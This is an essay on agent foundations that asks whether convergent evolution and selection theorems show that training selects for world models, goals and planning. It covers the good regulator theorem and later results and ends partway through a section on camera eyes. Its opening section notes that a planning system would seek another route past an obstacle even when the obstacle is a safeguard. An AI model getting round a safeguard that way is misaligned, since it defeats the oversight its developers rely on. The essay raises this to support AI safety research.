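# Does convergent evolution support claims that training selects for agent-like structure?

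## The claim and the argument from biology

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of similar features in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. Biologists study it to learn how predictable evolution is. Some AI safety researchers use it as evidence about what training neural networks will produce. Many of them work in agent foundations, the general study of what goals, beliefs and planning are and which systems have them. They hold that strong optimization of any kind reliably produces systems that contain goals, planning and a model of the world.

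The claim covers both natural selection and machine learning because both are selection processes, which keep or change systems according to how well they score. In natural selection, an organism's score is how well it reproduces. In gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, the score is the network's error, and each step adjusts the network's numerical parameters slightly in the direction that lowers that error. Natural selection has run for billions of years in many separate lineages, so its record is the closest thing to a natural test of the claim.

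The answer matters because a developer can test a trained system only on inputs that someone thinks to try. Suppose two networks escape every maze in a test set, one by following the left-hand wall and the other by building a map and planning a route. If the test mazes contain no loops, the developer can't tell the networks apart from the results. But if each network starts beside a free-standing block of wall, the wall-follower will circle the block forever, while the planner will find its way out. If training reliably produces planners, people can predict a good deal about how a system will behave in situations that no test covered. For example, it will look for another route when its usual one is blocked, even if the obstacle is a safeguard. The research group Dovetail argues in *Agent structure problem* that a negative answer would be useful too. It would mean that systems can perform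 well across a wide range of environments without being agents internally, and Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous.

### Behaviour and structure

Behaviour is agent-like if it reaches similar outcomes from many starting points and despite disturbances. A system has agent-like structure if it contains a world model, a goal representation, and a procedure that uses both to choose actions. The world model is internal state that can be used to predict the consequences of actions. The goal representation is internal state that specifies the outcomes the system steers towards, and it could change while the world model stays the same. For example, when a passenger names a new destination, a taxi driver uses the same knowledge of the streets to choose a different route.

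A thermostat shows the behaviour in a small way. It brings the room back to the set temperature whether the room starts hot or cold, and even if somebody opens a window. The dial is arguably a crude goal representation, since anyone can turn it. But an old mechanical thermostat contains little else but a metal strip that bends as it warms and breaks a circuit, and nothing in it predicts what the heater will do. The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards sugar by following the rise in concentration. John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, pointed out on the podcast AXRP (2022) that the working models of such cells are simple dynamical systems with the occasional feedback loop. Nobody has a method for reading goals or world models out of them.

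The lookup table is a more extreme case. It has one row for every possible history of observations, and each row gives the action that an expert planner would take. The table behaves exactly as the planner does, but it contains nothing except rows. If each observation can take just two values, the thirtieth step alone needs more than a billion rows, and every further step doubles the number. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) uses this growth to argue that tables cannot work for realistic agents in complex environments, and that whatever does pick good actions across many circumstances must contain something that predicts their outcomes. The argument against tables is convincing, but the claim about prediction is roughly what needs to be proved.

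In 2019 Scott Garrabrant put the question in its best-known form, asking whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, in a post listed on LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page. Garrabrant does not think a giant lookup table settles the matter, because something had to fill in the rows, and an optimizer may have been involved in that process even if the table contains none. This matters for animals because natural selection may have filled in the rows over thousands of generations, leaving an animal with the right responses but none of the machinery for working them out.

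Wentworth's own version is stricter. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), he asks for a proof that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small range of states, it very likely contains a world model and a search process. He gives "no credit" for showing that a system behaves as if it had them. Each must be a distinct part of the system. The search process accepts a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan, while the world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Information may pass between these parts and the rest of the system only through these inputs and outputs.

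Alex Flint, replying to Wentworth, described a program that would fail this standard and still plan well. It samples some possible world models, scores each against the evidence, adjusts its current plan according to each model in proportion to the score, and repeats. Flint argued that it should end up with the same plan as a program with a proper world model, though it never stores a best guess about the world. It needs more computation, and Flint thought the interesting result would be a proof that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate. That seems right, because selection may well favour programs that need less computation, while there is no reason for it to favour tidy internal structure as such.

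### The selection theorem programme

A selection theorem is a result about what kind of internal structure or behaviour a selection process favours in some class of environments. In 2021, Wentworth proposed a research programme to find such theorems. He noted in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021) that most existing ones concern optimal behaviour. They show that any system which does not act in a certain way does strictly worse than it could. He wanted theorems about internal structure, such as whether evolved agents have separate modules for world models, goals and search. He wrote that he thinks large-scale evolved agents in sufficiently complex environments do have them.

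His main reason is that a choice made while the system is running can depend on what the system has observed, whereas a choice that selection fixes in advance has to serve in every environment the system might meet. For example, selection can give a squirrel a taste for nuts, but the squirrel has to find out where this year's nuts are. So when the best action varies a lot and the available observations reveal how, it is better to leave some of the optimization to the system itself.

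Wentworth also expects selection to favour modular designs, whose parts interact through narrow channels. Organisms are plainly modular. Biologists can make bacteria follow a different chemical by swapping receptor circuits, or turn a fly's antennae into legs by altering particular genes. In simulations, modular systems evolve when the goals vary in a modular way. Wentworth adds that natural selection and gradient descent can find only broad optima, which are designs whose near neighbours also do fairly well. On this argument, modular designs should be broad optima because many changes inside a module don't affect how it interacts with the others.

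The calculus he offers for this last point seems to imply the opposite. For a performance peak over two parameters, with curvature *a* along one, *b* along the other and an interaction term *c* between them, the determinant that measures sharpness is *ab* − *c*². The area around the summit where performance stays within a given distance of the best is proportional to 1/√(*ab* − *c*²). If *a* and *b* stay fixed, weakening the interaction shrinks that area and makes the peak narrower. The verbal argument survives, but the formula doesn't support it. In a reply, Charlie Steiner also doubted the biology, suggesting that body-plan modules may exist so that a small mutation can make a big change that is not automatically bad, such as adding a whole extra segment. Modularity also falls well short of agency, since a body with a separate liver and heart is modular whether or not anything in it plans.

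Alex Altair of Dovetail tried to turn Garrabrant's question into something that mathematicians could prove or refute. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) he considers policies, meaning anything that takes in observations and puts out actions. Every policy runs for *T* time steps in every environment of some class. The class represents a task family, the range of tasks and environments on which selection acts. Altair discards every policy whose regret, the shortfall of its performance from the best achievable, is above a limit *r*. Some lookup tables remain, because for any good policy there is a table that copies it, so he also discards every policy whose description is longer than some length *L*. *L* must be large enough to allow at least one real agent, or no policy that performs well will remain. He hopes to find a function *f*(*T*, *r*, *L*) that gives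 the minimum degree of agent structure among the remaining policies, on a scale that might run from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. Ideally it would approach 1 as *T* grows and *r* and *L* shrink.

The argument only works if the task family is varied. Altair gives the example of mazes without loops, where following the left wall is a perfect strategy that requires virtually no agency. He also acknowledges that the scheme is not yet even a conjecture, because nobody has defined the degree of agent structure.

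*Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, a result from Dovetail's research fellowship, supports a small part of the claim. It treats policies as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, and lets the environment grow without end. A finite lookup table eventually runs out of rows and falls back on a default action, so in the long run its performance can grow no faster than that of a policy that always takes the same action. If a policy's performance grows faster than that of every such constant policy, it therefore can't be a lookup table, and its automaton must contain at least two distinct loops leading to different actions. This shows that some structure can be inferred from behaviour alone, though two loops are much less than a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026)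 prove stronger theorems, which derive predictive models or predictive internal state from good performance on a wide enough set of tasks.

### Convergence, homology and contingency

The textbook case of convergent evolution is the body shape shared by dolphins, ichthyosaurs and sharks. Dolphins descend from land mammals, and ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct marine reptiles, descended from land reptiles, but both evolved a spindle-shaped body, a narrow tail stem and a crescent-shaped tail like those of fast sharks. Measurements in *Skeletal convergence in thunniform sharks, ichthyosaurs, whales, and tunas* show that all four groups also share three features of the vertebrae, including a backbone that is thick for its length. The animals still differ in their tails. As *Flexibility of Heterocercal Tails* notes, the backbone runs into the upper lobe of a shark's tail and the lower lobe of an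 ichthyosaur's, and dolphins beat their tails up and down while sharks and ichthyosaurs beat theirs from side to side.

Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins all have backbones because their common ancestor had one. Similarity due to shared descent is called homology. It is much weaker evidence about selection than convergence is, since a feature can be widespread merely because one successful lineage left many descendants. Deep homology is a mixed case, in which features that evolved separately reuse the same inherited genes or cell types. The origins of such features were less independent than they looked.

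Squid and octopuses hunt in the same seas as sharks but have no backbone and look nothing like them. So the shark shape depends on an inheritance that might never have existed. This dependence of an outcome on earlier events or inherited features that could have been different is called contingency. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought contingency so pervasive that evolution would take an unpredictable course if the tape of life were replayed. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* (2026) contrasts Gould's view with the view that selection makes adaptation predictable under the same conditions.

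The essay *Contingency* shows how both can be partly right. Trees evolved many times, but only among vascular plants, which have tissue for carrying water and which evolved once. The useful question about any convergent feature is therefore what it is contingent on, and the answer depends on how the feature is defined. If a tree must have growth rings, trees are contingent on seed plants, a narrower group. The same will be true of agents. They have evolved everywhere if the definition is loose enough to include bacteria, but there may be rather few if it requires a separate world model and goal representation.

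A feature's basin of convergence is the set of starting points and conditions from which selection leads to that feature. For the shark shape, the basin includes having a backbone and chasing prey at speed through open water. Finding the edges of a basin is hard. A reader of *Contingency* objected that a feature that evolved only once may have spread so fast that it left no room for a second origin. The reply was that a single origin is indeed weak evidence of contingency on its own, but the case is much stronger if chance events also opened the way, as the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs did for the mammals.

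Identifying the selection pressure is hard too. The usual explanation of the shark shape is that it saves energy by reducing drag. Gutarra, Moon and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of body plan evolution on the hydrodynamic drag and energy requirements*, simulated water flow around digital models of nine ichthyosaurs and a bottlenose dolphin, and found that the change from eel-like to fish-like bodies had no major effect on drag. The usual explanation may therefore be wrong, or at least incomplete, even though the convergence itself is real.

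Some similarity would arise without any shared selection pressure, and that amount is the null expectation. It is presumably tiny for a complex organ but not for proteins. *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* explains that each position in a protein chain has only 20 possible values, so some matches will occur by chance. Whether two lineages count as similar also depends on the level of description, because they can look or function alike but differ in their underlying biology. In 86 species of jellyfish and their relatives, *Adaptive molecular convergence is pervasive across deep time* (2026) reports far-reaching convergence in proteins that is largely decoupled from convergence in visible traits.

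### From animals to AI

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar brought these ideas to AI alignment in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (2023). They imagine alien scientists who know the body shapes and family trees of Earth's animals but none of its physics. The aliens could probably work out something about how water behaves from the resemblance between sharks and dolphins. Kulveit and Hadshar suggest that people thinking about advanced AI are in a similar position, because the "physics" of intelligence is mostly unknown. Convergence among animals might reveal selection pressures that also act on AI systems. The drag simulations suggest that the aliens would make some mistakes.

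They argue that evolution searched through ways of controlling movement and processing information as well as through bodies, and that a solution which recurs in very different species, or in cultures and technologies too, is likelier to recur in AI. They do not expect everything about bodies to carry over. Kulveit's later *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same reasoning to concepts. Two other papers make the connection independently. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) draws an openly speculative link between the repeated evolution of eyes and the similar internal representations of differently built AI models. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) argues that a structure which both evolution and engineers keep finding is neither a biological accident nor an engineering artefact. This argument is weaker because biology and engineering are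 not fully independent. Brains inspired the first neural networks, and many networks learn from text and pictures that humans made.

Kulveit and Hadshar write that agency seems somewhat convergent, in that many different animals do things that an observer can usefully explain by their goals. But they also write that "most animals don't seem strongly agentic". To predict what an animal will do, one usually needs to know a lot about its instincts, habits and limits as well as its goal. They tentatively suggest that this is because pursuing a goal coherently takes more information processing, and the benefit often doesn't justify the extra energy. They also warn that much alignment research assumes some property, such as coherent goals or power-seeking, to be convergent without asking what conditions it depends on and whether advanced AI will meet them.

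### The argument in three premises

Put together, the argument from biology runs as follows:

1. Selection under shared demands reliably yields particular structures.
2. Agent-like structures are among them.
3. Training resembles natural selection in the respects that made those structures reliable.

If all three hold, training will reliably yield agent-like structures wherever it makes the same demands.

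The best evidence for the first premise would be a structure that arose many times from different starting points, more often than the null expectation, under a pressure that biologists can identify without looking at the structure. Lineages that met the same demand in quite different ways would count against the premise, or at least suggest a smaller basin, and so would deep homology. *What can be learned by scanning the genome for molecular convergence* raises the further concern that a recurring trait may reflect a shared limit on what selection can reach. Better solutions may exist that no lineage could reach, and a different selection process might find one of them.

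The second premise needs evidence about animals' internal workings. Behavioural ecologists often use optimality models, which predict a trait by finding which available option maximizes a stand-in for fitness under stated constraints. When such a model correctly predicts an animal's behaviour, that shows selection has shaped the behaviour well, but not that the animal performs a similar computation. The animal may be following a rule of thumb, a simple response to cues that approximates the optimal behaviour without computing it. Evidence for the premise would be separately evolved animals that choose well in situations their ancestors never faced, and that change course at once when an outcome loses its value to them. The premise is doubtful if rules of thumb account for most competent behaviour and fail where one would expect a rule to fail.

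The third premise would be stronger if trained networks developed the same structures as animals when they faced the same demands, and lost them when the demands went away. It would be weaker if the structures depended on something that training lacks. *The Resource Frame*, for instance, argues that current AI systems are selected for performing tasks and not for survival. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026) goes further and denies that the structures are there, describing language models as capable systems "without apparent agent structure", assembled from a vast number of short computations. Its author allows that long written reasoning may undo the argument, because it chains many such computations together. One reply was that humans mostly rely on shallow heuristics too.

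Similarities among AI systems also have to be counted more carefully than similarities among animals. Bats will never acquire the wings of birds, as *The Resource Frame* observes, but one laboratory can adopt another's design as soon as it is published. If ten networks share an internal structure, it may have arisen independently in each of them, or it may have arisen once and been copied in the other nine.

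## Theorems on what a capable agent must contain

An early selection theorem came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anything that successfully controls a system must model it. They hoped the proof would give brain science a theoretical basis. Because a brain regulates conditions for survival, neurologists would know in advance that it must contain models of its surroundings.

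### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's example of regulation is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird may come at any angle and the wind may blow from any side, and the hunter's brain has to respond so that the shot hits anyway. In general, the system's state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are, as low as possible. Entropy is 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely, 0.81 bits if one of the two occurs three times in four, and zero if the same outcome always occurs.

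The proof starts by supposing that, in some state of the system, an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Always producing whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes more predictable, which is impossible if the regulator is already optimal. So all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it needs only one of them. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has exactly one action for each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model.

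This is a very weak sense of "model", because a mapping can assign the same action to every state. A paperweight, for example, does the same thing in every wind and always keeps the paper in place. The outcome never varies, so its entropy is zero, and by this definition the paperweight is an optimal regulator and a model of the wind. An outcome can also have low entropy and be bad, as when a gardener lets the lawn die every summer.

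*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every regulator, including those that sense only part of their environment. It calls an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment, once started in suitable states, stay within a set of good states forever. An observer can then read each internal state of the agent as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs change consistently as new sensor readings arrive. On this reading, a thermostat whose metal strip has switched the heater on believes that the room is in the cooler part of its temperature range.

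But a doorstop is also a good regulator, even though it has only one internal state and so its belief can never change. Virgo and colleagues accept this and conclude that a model can be trivial and that it belongs to the observer as much as to the system. Because their theorem holds for everything that regulates, it can't be used to identify which regulators contain a world model that can predict anything.

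### Keeping information for later

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, suggests that Conant and Ashby's paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics. He points out that their proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so even a device that just copies its input counts as a model. In his repaired version, the regulator receives some information and must select what to store before it is given the task that the information is for.

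Suppose a scout looks over a valley and can carry back only a short note. The commander will later ask one question, such as where to cross the river or where to camp. If the commander always asks where to cross, the note needs only the name of a ford. If the commander might ask anything about the valley, the note has to contain everything the scout could work out about it and, since space is short, nothing else.

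In Wentworth's proof, if two observations give the same probabilities for the system's possible states, the best response to any later question is also the same, so a memory that stores as little as possible won't distinguish them. If they give different probabilities and the range of questions is wide enough, the best responses to at least one question will differ, so the memory must distinguish them. The memory must therefore encode exactly the posterior distribution, which is the probabilities of the system's possible states given what the regulator has observed.

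The memory is a model in a serious sense, but the proof needs strong conditions. The regulator has to act optimally, its memory has to contain nothing unnecessary, and information that arrives later has to determine which of many tasks the regulator faces. Animals meet these conditions only roughly. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so there is some selection against useless memories, but no animal acts optimally or has a perfectly economical memory. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* relaxes a different assumption of the 1970 proof by letting chance affect the outcome.

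### Reading a model off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* replaces optimality with a limit on how badly the agent may do. The environment has a finite number of states, and taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. Richens and colleagues define a world model as estimates of these transition probabilities. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It follows a goal-conditioned policy, which takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action, so the same agent can pursue many different goals.

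A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to some depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. With a failure rate of 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a gate sticks, so that a push opens it only 70% of the time. The agent can see the gate, and an observer who doesn't know the 70% figure wants to find it out from the agent's behaviour. The observer proceeds as follows:

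1. The observer gives the agent an either-or goal. It must push the gate ten times, returning to it after each attempt, and either at most *k* pushes succeed or more than *k* do. The agent has to commit itself to one of the two by its first action, for instance by stepping left for "at most *k*" and right for "more than *k*".
2. Nothing the agent does will change how often the gate sticks. The best it can do is to choose whichever alternative is likelier.
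3. The observer repeats the question with different values of *k*. When *k* is 6, "more than six" has a 65% chance, so a perfect agent steps right. When *k* is 7, "at most seven" has a 62% chance, and the agent steps left.
4. From this switch, the observer can infer that the gate opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 1,000 pushes instead of ten, the range would be only about 0.1 percentage points wide.
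5. The observer does the same for every combination of state, action and next state, and ends up with a model of the whole environment.

An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong value of *k*, but it can't choose a very unlikely alternative without exceeding its failure rate. This limits the error in the estimated probability. If the true probability is *P*, Richens and colleagues show that the estimate is off by at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))). For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate δ of 0.1 and a depth *n* of 100, that is about 0.07. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one, the bound is about the same at a depth of about 1,000. The error can still be large compared with a very small probability, so an agent may do well without learning about transitions that hardly ever happen.

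The horizon is essential. Richens and colleagues also prove that if every goal has to be achieved immediately after the first action, an agent can be optimal even though its choices put no useful limits on any transition probability. To open a gate on the first try, an agent only needs to know whether pushing is more likely to work than pulling, not how likely either is to work.

An experiment tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents were trained on increasing amounts of experience, and the method then reconstructed the environment from their choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the reconstruction was still low, and it shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts. So the result seems fairly robust, at least in small artificial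 worlds.

Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could also help explain animal minds. Biologists have proposed causes for advanced cognition such as complicated social lives or uncertain food supplies. On Richens and colleagues' argument, even without those causes, an animal needs a world model if it has to solve simple either-or navigation tasks at the first attempt, perhaps because failure would kill it. That model could then support many other abilities. The theorem doesn't quite establish this. A forager often faces choices that depend on how reliably an action pays off, but few that depend on whether it pays off more than 70 times in 100. Other tasks may require the same knowledge, as Richens and colleagues expect, but someone would have to show that animals actually face such tasks.

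What an agent must learn also depends on whether its goals vary or its environment does. In an unchanging world, an agent can achieve any goal by knowing that a falling barometer goes with an approaching storm, but if somebody starts tampering with barometers, it also needs to know which causes which. *General agents contain world models* compares its result with an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), which showed that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Coping with new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

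### Random, partial and average performance

Three papers from 2026 weaken the assumptions further. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows the agent to choose at random, for example stepping left 80% of the time and right 20%. The observer can still recover the transition probabilities, and the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but only if the failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that flips a coin for every either-or goal picks the better alternative half the time, so it always succeeds at least half as often as a perfect agent even though it has no information about the gate.

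Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed, and extends the result to environments the agent can only partly observe. The extension matters for animals, which never see the whole state of their surroundings. However, *What Capable Agents Must Know* points out that the goals themselves still have to be fully observed.

Most agents also don't need a complete model. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) consider agents that can bring about certain intended results, such as having a block in a robot's gripper. An action is an affordance in a given state if it reliably produces the intended result there. Reaching for a block is an affordance when the gripper is next to it, but not when the block is across the room. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that an agent that plans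 well over its affordances must encode a model of what those actions do. The theorem holds even if the agent does badly on a small proportion of tasks, but it doesn't imply that the agent models the rest of the world.

Their experiments suggest that a partial model can be better than a complete one. They used a language model to predict the results of a simulated robot's actions and searched those predictions for a way to move three blocks close together. When the search considered every action, it found no solution within its limit of four simulations. When the language model first picked out the possible actions, the search succeeded after 2.75 simulations on average. The averages cover only four runs, and the researchers built the partial model by prompting rather than finding it inside a trained agent. But the result is a reason to expect selection to favour models of what an organism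 can do rather than models of everything around it.

Aran Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* drops the requirement that the agent do reasonably well at every goal and requires only that its average regret be low. The argument again uses either-or bets. Suppose one side of a bet has a 75% chance of winning and the other 25%. The margin is the distance of these chances from an even bet, here 0.25. Each time the agent picks the worse side, it gives up 50 of a possible 75 percentage points, which is a regret of two thirds. If its average regret on such bets is 0.05, it can pick the worse side at most 7.5% of the time.

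Nayebi turns this into a limit on the average error of the reconstructed model:

average error ≤ *t*/√*n* + regret/*c* + *O*(1/*n*)

The numbers *t* and *c* depend on the chosen margin, and the last term becomes negligible as *n* grows. With a margin of 0.25, *t* is 1.73 and *c* is 0.67. Without the last term, a regret of 0.05 then gives a limit of about 0.25 for a depth of 100 and 0.09 for a depth of 10,000. When *n* is 1, the limit is above 1 and has no effect, since an error in a probability can't exceed 1. Nayebi notes that purely short-sighted goals don't require an accurate model.

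Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 shrinks the first term tenfold, but the regret term stays at 0.075. No choice of margin brings the regret term below 0.05, the regret itself. This limit exists because the regret is an average, and an agent with low average regret may be completely wrong about a few transitions.

In larger environments, average regret must be lower to show that an agent has learned anything. The average covers every combination of state, action and next state, and most of these transitions are rare or impossible. With 20 states, the average transition probability is exactly 1/20, because the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to one. An agent that answers "at most *k*" to every question will therefore be right nearly all the time, with an average regret of about 0.05, even though it has learned nothing. So the constant policy that was a problem for the good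 regulator theorem can satisfy this condition too, unless the regret is required to be well below one divided by the number of states.

In a separate set of theorems about partly observed environments, Nayebi guards against constant policies by assuming that each side of the bet is clearly better a fair share of the time. The most useful of these theorems concerns memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the food is probably on the left in one and probably on the right in the other, and the only clue is a lamp the agent passed earlier. If the agent's memory is the same in both corridors, it has to behave the same way in both, so it will be wrong in one of them. If the chances are 75% and 25%, its average regret over the two corridors is at least one third. An agent with low regret must therefore remember the lamp.

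Even an agent that bets perfectly reveals less in these environments. If each bet is only on whether an event is more likely than not, the agent can make identical choices in two environments with different probabilities. To recover the probabilities, the observer has to vary the odds. With ten levels of odds and a regret of 0.05, Nayebi's theorem still allows a typical error of about 0.32, so a useful reconstruction requires an agent with very low regret.

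Nayebi also derives what the paper calls informational modularity. If the tests fall into separate groups, such as tests about food and tests about predators, the agent's memory has to preserve the distinctions that matter within each group. This is weaker than ordinary modularity because the theorem doesn't require separate parts for food and predators. A single undivided memory could preserve both sets of distinctions. A related result is that if the right bet depends on a lasting condition, such as whether it is the season for predators, the agent has to track that condition. Nayebi compares such internal variables to simple functions of emotion.

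### What a single goal requires

All of these theorems except the doorstop's and the paperweight's require a range of tasks. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an agent with just one goal. The agent sees the state it is in, always takes the same action in that state, and collects as much reward as possible over time. The reward can be almost anything, as long as it isn't the same in every state. An observer starts out treating every possible set of the environment's transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal.

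The observer gains exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* is the number of actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits. There are 4¹⁰ possible policies, which is 2²⁰, or about a million. Each policy is best in an equal share of environments, because swapping the labels of the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to one in 2²⁰.

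Twenty bits is little information about such an environment, whose transition probabilities take 360 separate numbers to specify. The policy therefore reveals about an eighteenth of a bit per number. A table with ten rows, each naming the best action in one state, contains all 20 bits but doesn't predict anything. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form that an internal model takes. Their result shows that even a narrow agent must be fitted to its environment, but that this fit falls far short of a model that could serve a different goal.

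### Does evolution favour accurate perception?

Cognitive scientists have had a similar debate about perception. Donald Hoffman's "fitness beats truth" argument holds that natural selection favours perceiving what is useful over perceiving what is there. For example, an animal might need a moderate amount of water, with both too little and too much being dangerous. If it sees pools only as good or bad, a puddle and a lake will both look bad to it, but it will do as well as an animal that sees how much water there is, and it may need less brain to do so.

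Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, use evolutionary simulations to argue that evolution favors accurate perception when an animal's goals change but its senses stay the same. For example, an animal may sometimes want to drink from a pool and sometimes want to wade across it, and a pool that is good for one purpose may be bad for the other. If the animal can see only whether the pool is "good" or "bad" for drinking, its eyesight is no use for wading. Seeing the depth helps with both goals, and with any others that depend on depth.

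This is much the same reasoning as in Wentworth's repair, with the senses in place of the scout's note. The two sides needn't contradict each other, because Hoffman's argument is strongest for an animal with one fixed use for what it sees, while Berke and colleagues consider animals with many uses. Neither argument implies that perception will be accurate about features irrelevant to all of the animal's goals.

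### What the theorems leave open

A lookup table that copies a perfect planner, with a row for every combination of goal and history, would satisfy the main theorem of Richens and colleagues. An observer could give the table the either-or goals, note where its choices switch, and recover every transition probability. So satisfying the theorem doesn't rule out that an agent is a table rather than a planner. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem therefore doesn't establish agent structure by Wentworth's strict standard, which requires separate parts for modelling and search.

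These theorems don't limit memory or computation, so they don't rule out the table on the grounds that it would be far too large to build. Wentworth's repair does limit memory, but its result concerns only what the memory contains, and the part that chooses the action could be anything.

Another gap is that these results all assume an agent that already performs well. They show that an agent with low regret contains this information, but not that natural selection or gradient descent will get regret that low. An animal only has to do better than its competitors, which may be far from the best achievable. A lineage can also narrow its own task family by specializing, for example by living on one kind of leaf, and may then need less of a model than its ancestors did.

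The theorems also don't derive the agent's goal. In the work of Richens, Cifuentes and Nayebi, the experimenter gives the agent a goal or a bet, and the theorems assume that the agent can act on it. They therefore assume much of what makes a system agent-like. No experimenter gives a squirrel its goals, and its behaviour alone may not show what it wants or what it knows. If it runs past an oak, it may know that the tree has no acorns, or it may not be hungry. An observer who knows what the squirrel wants can infer what it knows, and vice versa. Coherence theorems try to derive goals from the consistency of an agent's choices.

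### Task breadth and horizon

The theorems support the prediction that a real system's internal structure will depend on the breadth and horizon of its task family. A system selected for one goal that it can achieve in a single step should need only a rule of thumb. A system selected for many one-step goals needs information about which action is best for each goal, but not about how the world will develop. When the goals are both varied and many steps away, the system needs predictive information, but only about the parts of the world that its tasks depend on. If the right choice depends on facts the system can no longer observe, it also needs a memory of them.

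The theorems support only half of this prediction. They show that broad, long-range competence requires predictive information, but not that narrow competence excludes it, because a system could carry a model it doesn't need. Predicting that narrow systems lack such models also requires assuming that models use enough resources for selection to remove them. If animals or networks with narrow tasks turn out to have rich world models anyway, something besides current demands must have produced them, such as inheritance from ancestors with broader tasks.

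The best test would compare systems that differ in the breadth or time horizon of their tasks but are otherwise similar. If the prediction is right, the system selected on broader or longer-horizon tasks should adapt better when a familiar route closes or a familiar food loses its value. Only evidence from inside the system can show whether it does so with a separate world model and goal representation.

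## Camera eyes

A camera eye has a single chamber with a lens at the front and light-sensitive cells at the back. It is the usual example of a complex organ that evolved more than once. Vertebrates, squid, octopuses, box jellyfish and spiders all have camera eyes, but the common ancestor of vertebrates and squid did not. Eyes are a good test of whether selection under shared demands reliably produces particular structures, because the demands come from the physics of light, and we can work out what an eye needs to see sharply without looking at any animal.

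### How a camera eye forms an image

Each cell in a flat light-sensitive patch receives light from every part of the scene, so the patch can register only how bright the surroundings are. If the patch sinks into a cup lined with dark pigment, the rim shades each cell from most directions, and different cells respond to different parts of the scene. Narrowing the mouth of the cup sharpens the image but darkens it. An opening a tenth as wide lets in a hundredth of the light. A lens can make the image both sharp and bright because it gathers light over a wide opening and bends the light from each point in the scene onto one point of the retina, the sheet of light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye.

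Nilsson (2009), in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, calculates that narrowing a cell's field of view from 180 degrees to 25 cuts the light it receives 42-fold. By the same geometry, narrowing it to one degree would cut the light about 26,000-fold. Animals offset some of this loss by folding the membrane that holds the light-sensitive pigment, so that light passes through many layers of it. But folding makes a cell at most about a thousand times more sensitive, which allows the field to narrow only to about 10 degrees. That is enough for steering around rocks, but not for chasing prey or recognizing a mate. Finer vision needs a lens. A lens one millimetre across has 10,000 times the light-gathering area of a cell ten micrometres across.

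Optics constrains the lens too. A ball of uniform material bends light too strongly near its edge, which blurs the image. According to *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, many of the features that vertebrate eyes share with those of cephalopods, such as squid and octopuses, serve to remove this blur.

### Nilsson and Pelger's calculation

Selection can produce a camera eye only if small improvements lead to it. In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, Nilsson and Pelger (1994) worked out such a route and estimated how long it would take. They started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. Each step changed some length, width or protein density by 1%, and every change had to let the eye pick up more spatial detail. The patch deepens into a cup, the opening narrows, and a region of denser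 protein becomes a lens. The whole route takes 1,829 steps, which multiply to 1.01¹⁸²⁹, or about an 80-million-fold change.

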